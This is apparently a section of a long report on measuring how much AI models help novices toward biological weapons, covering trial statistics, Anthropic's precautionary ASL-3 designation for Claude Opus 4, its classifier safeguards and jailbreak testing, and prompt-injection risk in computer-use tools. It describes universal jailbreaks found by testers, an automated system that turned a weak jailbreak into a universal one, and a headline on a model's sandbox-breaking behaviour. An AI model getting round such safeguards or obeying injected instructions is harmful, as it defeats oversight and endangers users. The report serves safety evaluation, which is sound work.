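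Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered one main measure of success, which was completing all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus). This avoided the kind of dispute that arose over OpenAI's study, because nobody could choose the main comparison after seeing the results. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all three tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

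### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Uplift can be expressed in two ways. If p₁ is the success rate with the model and p₀ the rate without it, then:

- uplift as a difference = p₁ − p₀
- uplift as a ratio, U = p₁ ÷ p₀

For the core sequence, p₁ is 4 ÷ 77, or 5.2%, and p₀ is 5 ÷ 76, or 6.6%. The difference is −1.4 percentage points and the ratio is 0.79. A ratio below 1 means the AI group did worse, but it had only one fewer success than the other group. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, its rate would have been 7.8% and the ratio 1.18.

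The table gives the same figures for each task. The numbers of people follow from the published rates and ratios.

| | Internet only (of 76) | With AI (of 77) | Difference in points | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Core sequence (main measure)** | 5 | 4 | −1.4 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring liquids | 59 | 63 | +4.2 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 42 | 53 | +13.6 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
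| Assembling DNA | 14 | 12 | −2.8 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 9 | 14 | +6.3 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 5 | 8 | +3.8 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The 95% interval is roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data. All six intervals include 1, so each result is consistent with AI making no difference.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends the ratio as the main measure of harmful uplift because it is easy to interpret and has no units. Anthropic has used it too, including in its trial of Claude Opus 4. But a ratio doesn't show how often people succeed. A model that doubles the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 adds one success per thousand attempts, while a model that doubles it from 30% to 60% adds 300. A safeguards team needs the difference between the two rates to estimate how many more attacks would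 succeed.

The ratio also has a ceiling, because no group's success rate can exceed 100%. In Hong's trial, 55% of the internet group grew cells, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.8 even if everyone in the AI group had succeeded. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model enables people to do something they could not do before, but in a small trial it may only be chance. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, a control group of 25 people will have no successes about 18% of the time.

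### The signs that AI helped a little

The cell-growing task gives the best evidence of uplift in the trial. More people in the AI group succeeded, and they did so about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed significance among all participants (P = 0.059) but reached it among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (P = 0.025). The second result calls for caution because group assignment may have affected who dropped out, although almost equal numbers left each group (12 and 13).

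Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, reasoning that each one involves a separate skill, whereas OpenAI did make such a correction in 2024. A Bonferroni correction for the four tasks used as secondary measures would require P below 0.0125, and neither result on cell growing would pass. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend reporting the figures with and without the correction, which lets readers see how much depends on this choice.

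Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. The model assumes that AI has a similar but not identical effect on each task, so a noisy estimate for one task is pulled towards the estimates for the others. It also accounts for differences in skill between participants. For a typical task of this kind, the model estimates that AI multiplies the success rate by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%.

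The same model estimates a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, even though the raw ratio is 0.79, because it also uses results from the other tasks, most of which went slightly better with AI. This is reasonable if AI helps in similar ways across the tasks. However, the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the test they had registered. They did get similar pooled estimates with several other models.

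Readers also can't multiply the 1.4 for each task to get the uplift for a whole project, because success on one task is related to success on the next and an easy task leaves less room for improvement. If three tasks were independent and each had a ratio of 1.42, the combined ratio would be about 2.9, more than twice the model's estimate for the three core tasks.

When the researchers divided the tasks into smaller steps, the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent leads would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step has also passed the first four, so a small early lead can reappear at each later step. Still, the result fits the other signs that AI helped novices get started and make progress. That matters for safety because someone with more than eight weeks might turn this progress into success.

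The participants' behaviour may help explain why the help was limited. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, which could have helped a model identify what was going wrong. When they asked for help with assembling DNA, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Novices may need training in how to ask, or enough knowledge of biology to notice a wrong answer.

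### How many people a trial needs

A trial can miss a real effect if it has too few people. Researchers call the chance of detecting an effect of a given size the trial's power. A common approximation for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. Suppose AI doubled the success rate on the core sequence from 6.6% to 13.2%. The calculation is then:

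n = 7.85 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) ÷ 0.00436 ≈ 318

Researchers would need about 320 people in each group, or 640 in total, more than four times as many as took part. The formula allows for an effect in either direction, but Hong and colleagues tested only whether AI improved success, which would require about 250 per group.

The next table applies the formula to other effects. The last column uses 95% power, the level Vaccaro and colleagues recommend for safety tests. The figures are approximate, especially for small groups.

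| True ratio | Success with AI (6.6% without) | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.42 | 9.4% | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 13.2% | 320 | 530 |
| 3 | 19.8% | 100 | 165 |
| 5 | 33.0% | 32 | 53 |

Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people per group because they expected much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Forecasters, including subject experts, predicted 12% and 27%. The DNA and virus tasks proved much harder than the researchers or forecasters expected. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which here means a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%.

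Recruiting 640 people would be expensive and raise a safety problem. OpenAI kept its 2024 study small partly because each repetition exposes another group of people to information about biological threats. Hong's separate, harmless tasks reduce this danger, but participants still learn practical skills.

Easier tasks would also increase statistical power. If 30% of the control group succeeded, about 40 people per group would be enough to detect a doubling of the success rate. But a task that many novices can do without AI provides less evidence about the difficult steps that might stop an attacker. Giving people more time would help without changing the task, but it would lengthen an already slow trial.

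### What a null result can rule out

A null result, in which researchers find no significant difference, does not show that the difference is zero. Hong's interval for the core sequence runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with an AI model cutting success by about three quarters or more than doubling it. They are evidence against a tripling, at least for these people, tasks and models.

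How much the trial rules out also depends on whether uplift is measured as a difference or a ratio. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9 points. This excludes the 21.6-point increase the researchers used in their planning, but the ratio they assumed, about 2.1, is still possible.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend using an equivalence test to support a claim of safety. Researchers decide beforehand how much uplift would matter, then check whether the trial can exclude that amount. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern. Hong's trial would pass comfortably at that limit but fail at a limit of 2, so researchers need to justify their choice using the threat model. A limit of 5 seems lenient for a pandemic weapon, because a model that quadrupled novices' chances would stay below it.

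*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (James Zhang, 2026) quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian parliamentarians in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". This is slightly too strong, because a well-designed trial can put an upper limit on uplift under the conditions it tests, though real attackers may face different conditions.

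Hong's participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Either task could stop a real novice, with or without AI, but a model might also help with both. Participants worked alone, whereas attackers might work as a team. They were paid volunteers with limited hours, and a determined person might spend much longer learning how to use the models. Some of these differences may make the estimate of how much AI helps too high and others may make it too low, so nobody can correct it by simply raising or lowering it. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

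### Trials take longer than model releases

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, when Hong's trial had about two weeks left. Claude Opus 4.1 arrived four days before the end. The researchers gave both to the AI group, but the group had already done most of its work with older models. They published the results in February 2026, almost six months after the last session. By then, according to Hong and colleagues, specialised biology systems such as Biomni Lab had significantly reduced errors in sequence analysis, an area where the trial's models had performed poorly.

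A developer cannot easily wait this long before every release, but if it relies on an older trial, it has to assume that the new model helps about as much as the old one. In a paper dated 28 January 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues proposed using existing trials to learn how uplift depends on benchmark scores, then predicting a new model's uplift from its scores alone. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, which a model can answer in hours.

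They propose a regression, a standard method for fitting a formula to past data:

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

U is the uplift ratio, and each BM is a model's score on one benchmark. Each β is the regression's estimate of how much the predicted uplift changes when the corresponding score rises by one point. The researchers suggest choosing different benchmarks for each danger, such as graduate-level biology exams for biological risk. Developers would then run human trials as spot checks and whenever the predicted uplift passed a set limit.

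Vaccaro and colleagues have not yet fitted the formula to data, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose researchers have trials of six models that scored 35, 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 on one benchmark, and the best-fitting line is U = 0.4 + 0.02 × score. For a new model that scores 80, the line predicts a ratio (U) of 2.0, which means the model would double people's success rate.

The prediction has a wide margin of error. Suppose the measured ratios typically fall 0.3 above or below the line. The 95% prediction interval would then be about ±0.9 for a model in the middle of the tested range, but about ±1.6 at a score of 80, because a small error in the slope grows with distance. The new model's true ratio could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6. This also assumes that the relation continues as a straight line, which the six trials cannot show.

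Real data may be noisier than the data in the example. In the earlier studies that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a ratio of 2.1 in one Anthropic trial and 1.5 in another. Both trials asked people to draft plans for acquiring biological weapons. Because the model was the same, no benchmark score could predict both ratios. The collection contains only nine numerical ratios, from trials with different tasks and scoring methods.

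### Whether the relation holds for stronger models

One reason to doubt it is saturation, which happens when models score so high on a test that their scores no longer distinguish them. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, from early 2025, describes how quickly this was happening. LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on finding and fixing errors in laboratory instructions, close to the 79% that human experts achieved with internet access. If a later model moved from 95% to 98% on the benchmark in the example, its predicted ratio would rise by only 0.06, however much more useful it had become. Researchers can switch to harder benchmarks, but they would then need to test the models from the old trials on those benchmarks too.

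A more basic problem is that uplift depends on the task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, 2026) reports a trial in which novices worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had scores from experts using the internet, and the novices with language models outperformed the experts on three of them.

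The lower end of that interval is just above the upper end of Hong's interval for a typical laboratory task. The two figures do not contradict each other, because the trials measured different things. Novices at a computer could often use the model's answers directly, while novices in a laboratory still had to carry them out by hand. But a regression based on the computer tasks would have predicted far more uplift than Hong and colleagues found in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues had chosen their models for strong scores on biology benchmarks.

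Zhang also found that the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models' abilities. Better user training or a simpler interface could increase uplift without changing any benchmark score. This is why Vaccaro and colleagues want trials to include a third condition, in which the AI does the task without a person. If the AI alone scores much higher than people with AI, uplift could rise quickly as users improve.

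The relation could therefore change in either direction as models get stronger. It could flatten if hands-on skill becomes the main obstacle, because better written answers would then add little. It could also steepen suddenly if a new model removes the last obstacle stopping most novices, for example by watching them on camera as they work and correcting their technique. A line fitted to weaker models would miss either change. Missing the steepening could lead the developer to predict a low ratio and decide that a human trial was unnecessary.

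Vaccaro and colleagues limit this danger by proposing the method for minor versions of a model and keeping the spot checks. It would also help to run a new trial whenever a model scores above every model in the existing data, even if the predicted uplift is low. That would apply to many releases since February 2026, when Hong and Zhang both published, because neither trial could include a later model. The regression could save months when a minor update scores between two models already tested, but only new data from people using a clearly stronger model can show whether the regression still holds for it.

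## Claude Opus 4: a release when uplift could not be ruled out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than it had given any earlier model. Its tests could no longer rule out that the model could help a novice obtain a biological weapon, though Anthropic had not found that it could. The company therefore treated the model as past the capability threshold, a step called a precautionary designation.

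At the time, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All earlier Claude models had run under ASL-2, which Anthropic describes as including training models to refuse weapons requests and defending against opportunistic theft of their weights. ASL-3 protections had to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. A model needed ASL-3 if it could help novices to a degree close to the later CB-1, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was far enough below that level. ASL-4, the forerunner of CB-2, concerned help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources.

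### The biological tests

Most of the tests in the Opus 4 system card were rule-out tests. Anthropic uses these to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because the model scores below a threshold that a dangerous model should reach. A rule-in test shows that a model has the ability. Rule-in tests take much more work because they need a higher threshold and usually human volunteers.

The test closest to the threat model was an uplift trial. Groups of 8 to 10 novices had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

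| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

In its threat analysis, Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more a significant additional risk. Every participant's plan contained critical failures. In an earlier round, people using Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a ratio of 1.53 after Deloitte updated its rubric. Vaccaro and colleagues list two ratios for this model, and 1.53 may be the lower one. If so, a change in grading could explain part of the difference.

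The trial probably could not have produced the worrying fivefold ratio. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, point out that five times the control group's 25% is 125%. If scores stop at 100%, the ratio could not exceed 4. Anthropic's alternative limit was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If this means the difference between the two scores, it was also unreachable, since the largest possible difference was 0.75. On these assumptions, the trial could reassure Anthropic about a weak model but could not have placed any model in the worrying range.

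The other tests for the ASL-3 level gave mixed results.

| Test | Anthropic's limit | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks, best of five attempts | Below 50% rules the ability out, above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average, 22.1% | Above it, but so was Sonnet 3.7 |
| Questions on biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on more than 80% of the 33 questions | Better than experts on 17 |
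| LAB-Bench, four parts | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Getting a design past DNA suppliers' screening | A complete, working design | Not achieved |

Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte also questioned the model for three days. They reported that it substantially increased risk at some steps toward a weapon, but also made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

The ASL-4 result was clearer, and Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was still far from that threshold. An outside expert who spent two days on the design of new threats found Opus 4 about as capable as Sonnet 3.7, and the model scored clearly below the limit on four of six computational biology tasks.

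### The argument for the decision

Anthropic's reasoning has four steps:

1. It could show that its earlier models were below the ASL-3 threshold.
2. It could not show this for Opus 4.
3. Stronger safeguards were ready.
4. It therefore applied them to Opus 4.

The evidence only partly supports the claim about earlier models. Sonnet 3.7 had already outscored the experts on virology questions and on 18 of the 33 weapons questions, one more than Opus 4 did. Anthropic must have based its confidence in Sonnet 3.7 mainly on the uplift trial, the specialists' judgement and the long virology tasks.

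Claude Sonnet 4, which shares a system card with Opus 4, is a harder case because Anthropic kept it at ASL-2. It scored 55% and 64% on the virology tasks, in the middle range where Anthropic's rule calls for more evaluation. The uplift trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the final one. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the decision.

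Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the limit of 2.8, but Anthropic said it was close enough that ASL-3 could not be ruled out. The size of the trial supports this. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for Opus 4's ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6, which includes the limit. The interval for Sonnet 4 runs from about 1.2 to 2.5, wholly below the limit. On those assumptions, the trial justifies treating the two models differently.

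Ho and Berg, who compared the biological tests of eight developers for the research institute Epoch AI, judged the decision "largely justified" because the danger was plausible and the available tests could not rule it out. They did not think the tests gave strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to build weapons, since none of the tests required physical work. The laboratory trial of novices later that summer supports their caution about written tests, though it was too small to rule out a doubling of success.

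A rule like this needs a limit, or any developer with poor tests would have to designate every model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave one when he told Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, that the model was close enough to the threshold that the company could not rule the danger out. Anthropic could also return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if later tests cleared it.

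Anthropic calls the decision to apply ASL-3 protections proactive, and it did start preparing early. When it launched Sonnet 3.7, it said its next models might need them. But its policy required these protections for any model it could not show was far enough below the threshold. Since the tests did not show this for Opus 4, the realistic alternative was to delay the release.

### Six safeguards

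Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains what "ready" meant. Its threat model is a person without expertise who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. The model's trained refusals would block most of those answers, so this person needs a jailbreak, a prompting method that gets around the model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a subject. Such jailbreaks were easy to find for most AI models in 2025, and Anthropic aimed to make them rare for Opus 4.

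It added six measures to the trained refusals:

- Real-time classifiers are separate language models that read both the user's messages and Claude's answers and stop an answer that would help with a weapon. Anthropic calls them Constitutional Classifiers. They have to be small, because users are waiting for a reply.
- Offline monitoring uses more powerful classifiers to check conversations later. It cannot stop an answer, but it can find a jailbreak that got through and show how often this happens.
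- Access controls let some customers with a legitimate need use the model without the real-time classifiers. Anthropic first checks by hand whether the organisation is genuine, follows its policies and keeps its data secure.
- A bug bounty pays $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, and more for one that works on more questions. If a skilled tester needs 50 hours to find one, the top payment comes to $520 an hour.
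- For threat intelligence, Anthropic pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and for stolen credentials, especially those of exempt customers.
- Rapid response covers the repairs. Anthropic can often adjust a classifier within 1 to 10 days, but a deeper weakness may take weeks or months.

Someone who stole the weights could run the model without any of this. ASL-3 therefore includes more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to authorise access to the weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights. Because the weights are a very large file, stealing them under this limit would take a long time, giving the security team a chance to notice.

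### What testers found

The largest tests used earlier versions of the classifiers.

| Test | Effort | Breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Invited testers | 405 people, over 3,000 hours in total | No universal jailbreak that kept most of the model's detail |
| Public challenge with eight questions | 339 people got past the first question | Four people answered all eight, after at least 33 hours each and 50 on average |
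| Bug bounty, up to the release | Open to outside researchers | One universal jailbreak, which Anthropic fixed after paying $25,000 |

The figure in the last row comes from Perrigo. The Safeguards Report adds that the bounty and other testing found several methods that could extract some information, usually of much lower quality.

These results do not transfer directly to Opus 4. Anthropic used smaller classifiers in the product and tuned them to block fewer harmless requests, and both changes could make them easier to get past. The questions in the public challenge were also about chemical weapons, while the main concern was biological weapons.

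Anthropic tried to close the gap with automated tests. It disguised 25 harmful biology questions in many known ways, producing about 10,000 prompts, and the new classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. On a set of successful attacks from earlier testing, they scored 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for the older system. This is good evidence that the smaller classifiers were no worse at stopping old attacks. It is weaker evidence about new ones, and 10,000 variations on 25 questions are much less informative than 10,000 different questions.

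A jailbreak may also make a model's answers worse. Across the eight questions in the public challenge, successful answers averaged 4.8 points on Anthropic's rubric, while an unprotected model averaged 7.0. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the gap exists only because testers moved on once they had a passing score.

Anthropic tested this more directly in a small uplift trial. It split 24 novices with science backgrounds into three groups of eight and asked them to plan how to acquire a virus. One group had the internet, one had an unprotected model, and one had a protected model with a tool that applied a known jailbreak. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group, even though it had an extra day. With groups this small, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak,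 and Anthropic warns that other jailbreaks may degrade the answers less.

Anthropic tested rapid response separately. It took about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks, trained a classifier on variations of the older half and tested it on the newer half. The classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to build and cut the attackers' success rate from 11% to 0.53%. But the share of harmless graduate-level biology questions that the classifiers blocked also rose, from 17.9% to 21.5%.

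Government testers had much more success than the public did. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work by the American and British institutes on Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1. The institutes received versions of the models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with the design of the safeguards, a record of known weaknesses and the classifiers' live scores. With this access, they found several weaknesses before and after release, including universal jailbreaks. One jailbreak exposed a flaw so basic that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching it.

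An ordinary attacker would not have that inside information, so the institutes' success does not mean that Opus 4 was easy to misuse. Safeguards teams should still worry about the automated system the testers built, which turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. If attackers can build similar systems, the 50 hours of skilled work in the public challenge will no longer be a useful estimate of the effort a breach takes.

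### Whether the safeguards were enough

Anthropic interpreted the ASL-3 standard as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, and it did not claim that nobody would ever break the safeguards. It considered a publicly known universal jailbreak the most likely path. It expected one to be available on at most one day in every 5 to 10, because jailbreaks would be hard to find, and Anthropic would detect them through its bounty and monitoring, then block them quickly.

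Anthropic also considered whether attackers might find or buy a private jailbreak, misuse a trusted customer's access, steal the weights, or piece together an answer from harmless-looking questions. It judged each of these unlikely. A private jailbreak, for instance, stays useful for long only if the attacker finds it well before any bounty hunter does. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report keeps this approach and includes a section on how often such jailbreaks were available and how they were fixed.

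At the estimated rate of one day in 5 to 10, an attacker who needs advice on 30 separate days would take 150 to 300 days instead of 30, assuming they can use every jailbreak as soon as it appears. The delay gives investigators more time to notice, but a patient attacker could still finish if nobody noticed.

The argument is weaker still if the attacker can get most of the help in one sitting. Anthropic assumed that a novice needs sustained advice, but acknowledged that someone might draw up a good plan quickly and carry it out alone. This possibility is hard to set aside because, in Anthropic's own uplift trial, people using Opus 4 more than doubled the control group's score within two days. However, all their plans had critical failures, and even a good plan is far from a finished weapon. Anthropic says its classifiers also reduce the risk from short exchanges, but it is less sure by how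 much.

The final step, that Anthropic applied the safeguards, was true of its public products but not of the contractor platforms, where an eleven-month gap, reported by The Next Web, began in the month of the release. In the Safeguards Report, Anthropic had said that it would treat any period without working output classifiers as somewhat worse than one with a universal jailbreak, and that it expected such periods to be rare. It had also promised regular checks that the safeguards worked the same way across products. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its past estimate of the risk from known weapons after the gap came to light, though no higher than "low".

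### CB-1 in later models

Over the next sixteen months, Anthropic's statements about its models' ability to help with known weapons became firmer. It could not rule out that Opus 4 had this ability. In April 2026, according to hugobowne's unofficial summary, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview said the model had likely crossed the CB-1 threshold. In June Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and it later did the same for Claude Opus 5. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said outright that it judged the model to have them.

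Part of the evidence behind the change was a new uplift trial in virology. *RSP Evaluations*, from the same unofficial site, reports that people using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using the earlier Opus 4.6. The average score was 0.27 in the control group and 0.68 in the best group with Mythos Preview, a ratio of about 2.5, which is almost the same as Opus 4's. The two trials used different tasks and marking, so the ratios are not directly comparable, but their similarity suggests that Anthropic did not move from doubt to likelihood because of the ratio. The number of critical failures is more informative, because a single one may ruin a plan that scores well overall.

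Since Mythos 5, Anthropic has sold each underlying model in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable, the public version, has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and that organisations doing beneficial research can apply for Mythos. When Fable's classifiers block a request, a less capable model answers it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak.

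The ASL-3 classifiers targeted a narrow set of weapons tasks, but Fable's blocked most biology research, including requests from many honest users. In August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 kept the August settings, about 9 of every 100 original blocks would remain in Fable 5.2.

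Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. A fall in blocked requests cannot show this by itself, because the filter could have become either more accurate or looser. Blocked biology requests now go to Opus 5, which Anthropic also treats as having CB-1 capabilities, so Fable's protection depends partly on Opus 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted, so the risk is no longer confined to tests.

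### Why Anthropic says no model has reached CB-2

Anthropic has become less certain that its models fall below the threshold for new weapons. It called Opus 4 far from the ASL-4 threshold. A later Claude system card lists an uplift trial and red-teaming with the American institute at the ASL-4 level, so human testing had moved on to the harder question of new weapons. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help attackers with ample resources. It also judged Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

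The release decision now depends on how much uplift a model gives, as Mythos 5.2 shows. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the system card on an exercise with one scenario about viruses that infect bacteria and another about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have done the task in 16 hours without the model. If they used all 16 hours, or two working days, the model made them about seven times as fast.

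However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited studies that were only loosely relevant and presented small variations on existing work as new ideas. Rare experts are valuable largely because they avoid such mistakes. CB-2 now depends on whether a model can replace those experts, so a very fast assistant with poor judgement stays below it. The same results would have been harder to dismiss under the wording that Anthropic dropped in May 2026.

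Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but objects that Anthropic does not say what result would have put it above CB-2. Without a stated limit, each model can look like a small step from the last. He also doubts the method would catch a sudden change in advance.

### The developer as its own judge

Anthropic chose the tests, set the limits and decided what the results meant. Perrigo notes that the policy was voluntary and that the company itself judged whether it was complying. Ho and Berg add that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, since a finding of danger brings extra work and restrictions. Outsiders could not check the Opus 4 trial because Anthropic published neither the rubric nor its reasons for setting the limits at 2.8 and 5.

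The best reply is that Anthropic did not use the result as an excuse to stop, although Opus 4's ratio was inside the acceptable range. Deloitte graded the trial, and outside testers received the complete assessment, including results too sensitive to publish. Anthropic also disclosed more than its competitors. Ho and Berg counted ten biological evaluations for Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists such a trial for only one of seven companies, Anthropic.

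This reply works better for CB-1 than for CB-2. The Opus 4 decision added costs and caused some false blocks, but Anthropic could still sell the model. A finding that a model had reached CB-2 would put the company in a much more awkward position, because it recommends safeguards for that level that it does not say it expects to achieve. Its good conduct when it could be cautious and still sell the model is only modest evidence of how it would act then.

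Outside review could supply some of what is missing. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR drew on a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report. This shows that an outsider can examine confidential evidence, although METR's review covered automated research and did not test the biological findings.

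MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* asks Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run more tests with people and commission independent risk assessments. At the time of Mythos 5.1, the newest automated CB-2 test MCNAIR knew of dated from the Opus 4.8 system card in May. Without waiting for new tests or assessments, Anthropic could also answer Mowshowitz's objection by publishing, before the next expert exercise, the feasibility score that would count as crossing the threshold.

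## Computer use and ChatGPT agent: when a product change needs new tests

Claude Opus 4 needed stronger protections because the model had improved. A company can also raise the risk by changing the product around a model, for example by letting it browse the web, run code or operate a computer. Earlier tests may then understate what customers can do with the model, so the company has to decide which changes require new tests.

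### Spam and Claude's computer-use tool

Before launching computer use, Anthropic found that the tool could help people distribute spam as well as write it. A spammer has to open accounts, fill in forms and press send thousands of times, and a model that can operate a computer could take over this work.

Anthropic responded with new detection methods and the option of switching the tool off for suspicious accounts. Someone who loses the tool can still chat with Claude, so a mistaken decision harms an honest customer less than a ban would. If a classifier detects a likely spam attempt, Anthropic can also automatically add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a few cases, stop the reply. It can also warn the account's owner or close the account. Because a single message sent through a browser reveals little, the company summarises computer-use activity and looks for abuse across the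 whole account.

The tool also put honest users at risk. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, hoping a model will follow them instead of its user's. A model that can click and type could then send the user's private data to the attacker. Anthropic added protections against this before the launch.

The tests led to changes, but Anthropic's account gives no figures for how much spam the tool could add or how well the new measures worked, so outsiders can't judge how serious the risk was.

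### Why OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent as High

OpenAI published far more about its launch of ChatGPT agent. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (17 July 2025) describes a product that combines deep research, which searches many sources and writes long reports, with Operator, which uses a web browser on the user's behalf. ChatGPT agent can also run code in a terminal and read the user's files in services such as Google Drive. It uses a new model from the same family as OpenAI's o3, so a comparison with o3 measures the combined effect of new training and new tools.

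OpenAI treated the ChatGPT agent launch as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Three months earlier, OpenAI had said its tests showed that its most advanced models were not capable enough to pose severe biological risks, even without safeguards. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who said that releasing ChatGPT agent without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible."

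Anthropic had made its precautionary decision two months earlier because it considered its results too close to its limits. OpenAI argued that its previous models were already near the High threshold and that, although each recent improvement looked minor, enough minor improvements could push a model over it. The next month, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking, a version of GPT-5, the same precautionary rating.

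The automated tests fit this description of slow progress. OpenAI ran them on versions of the model that included one with its refusals removed.

| Test | Comparison | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions on five stages of making a weapon | o3 with browsing scored above 20% at each stage | Also above 20% at each stage |
| 350 virology questions with images | Average human score, 40% | Above 40%, but no higher than earlier models |
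| 108 questions on correcting laboratory instructions | Median expert 42%, experts' consensus 54% | Best of the models, but below both |
| Questions on hands-on knowledge | Strong PhD expert (80th percentile) 63%, experts' consensus 80% | Above 63%, but not above 80% |

These scores alone would not justify a new rating. GPT-4o, a much older model, also beat the human average on the virology questions.

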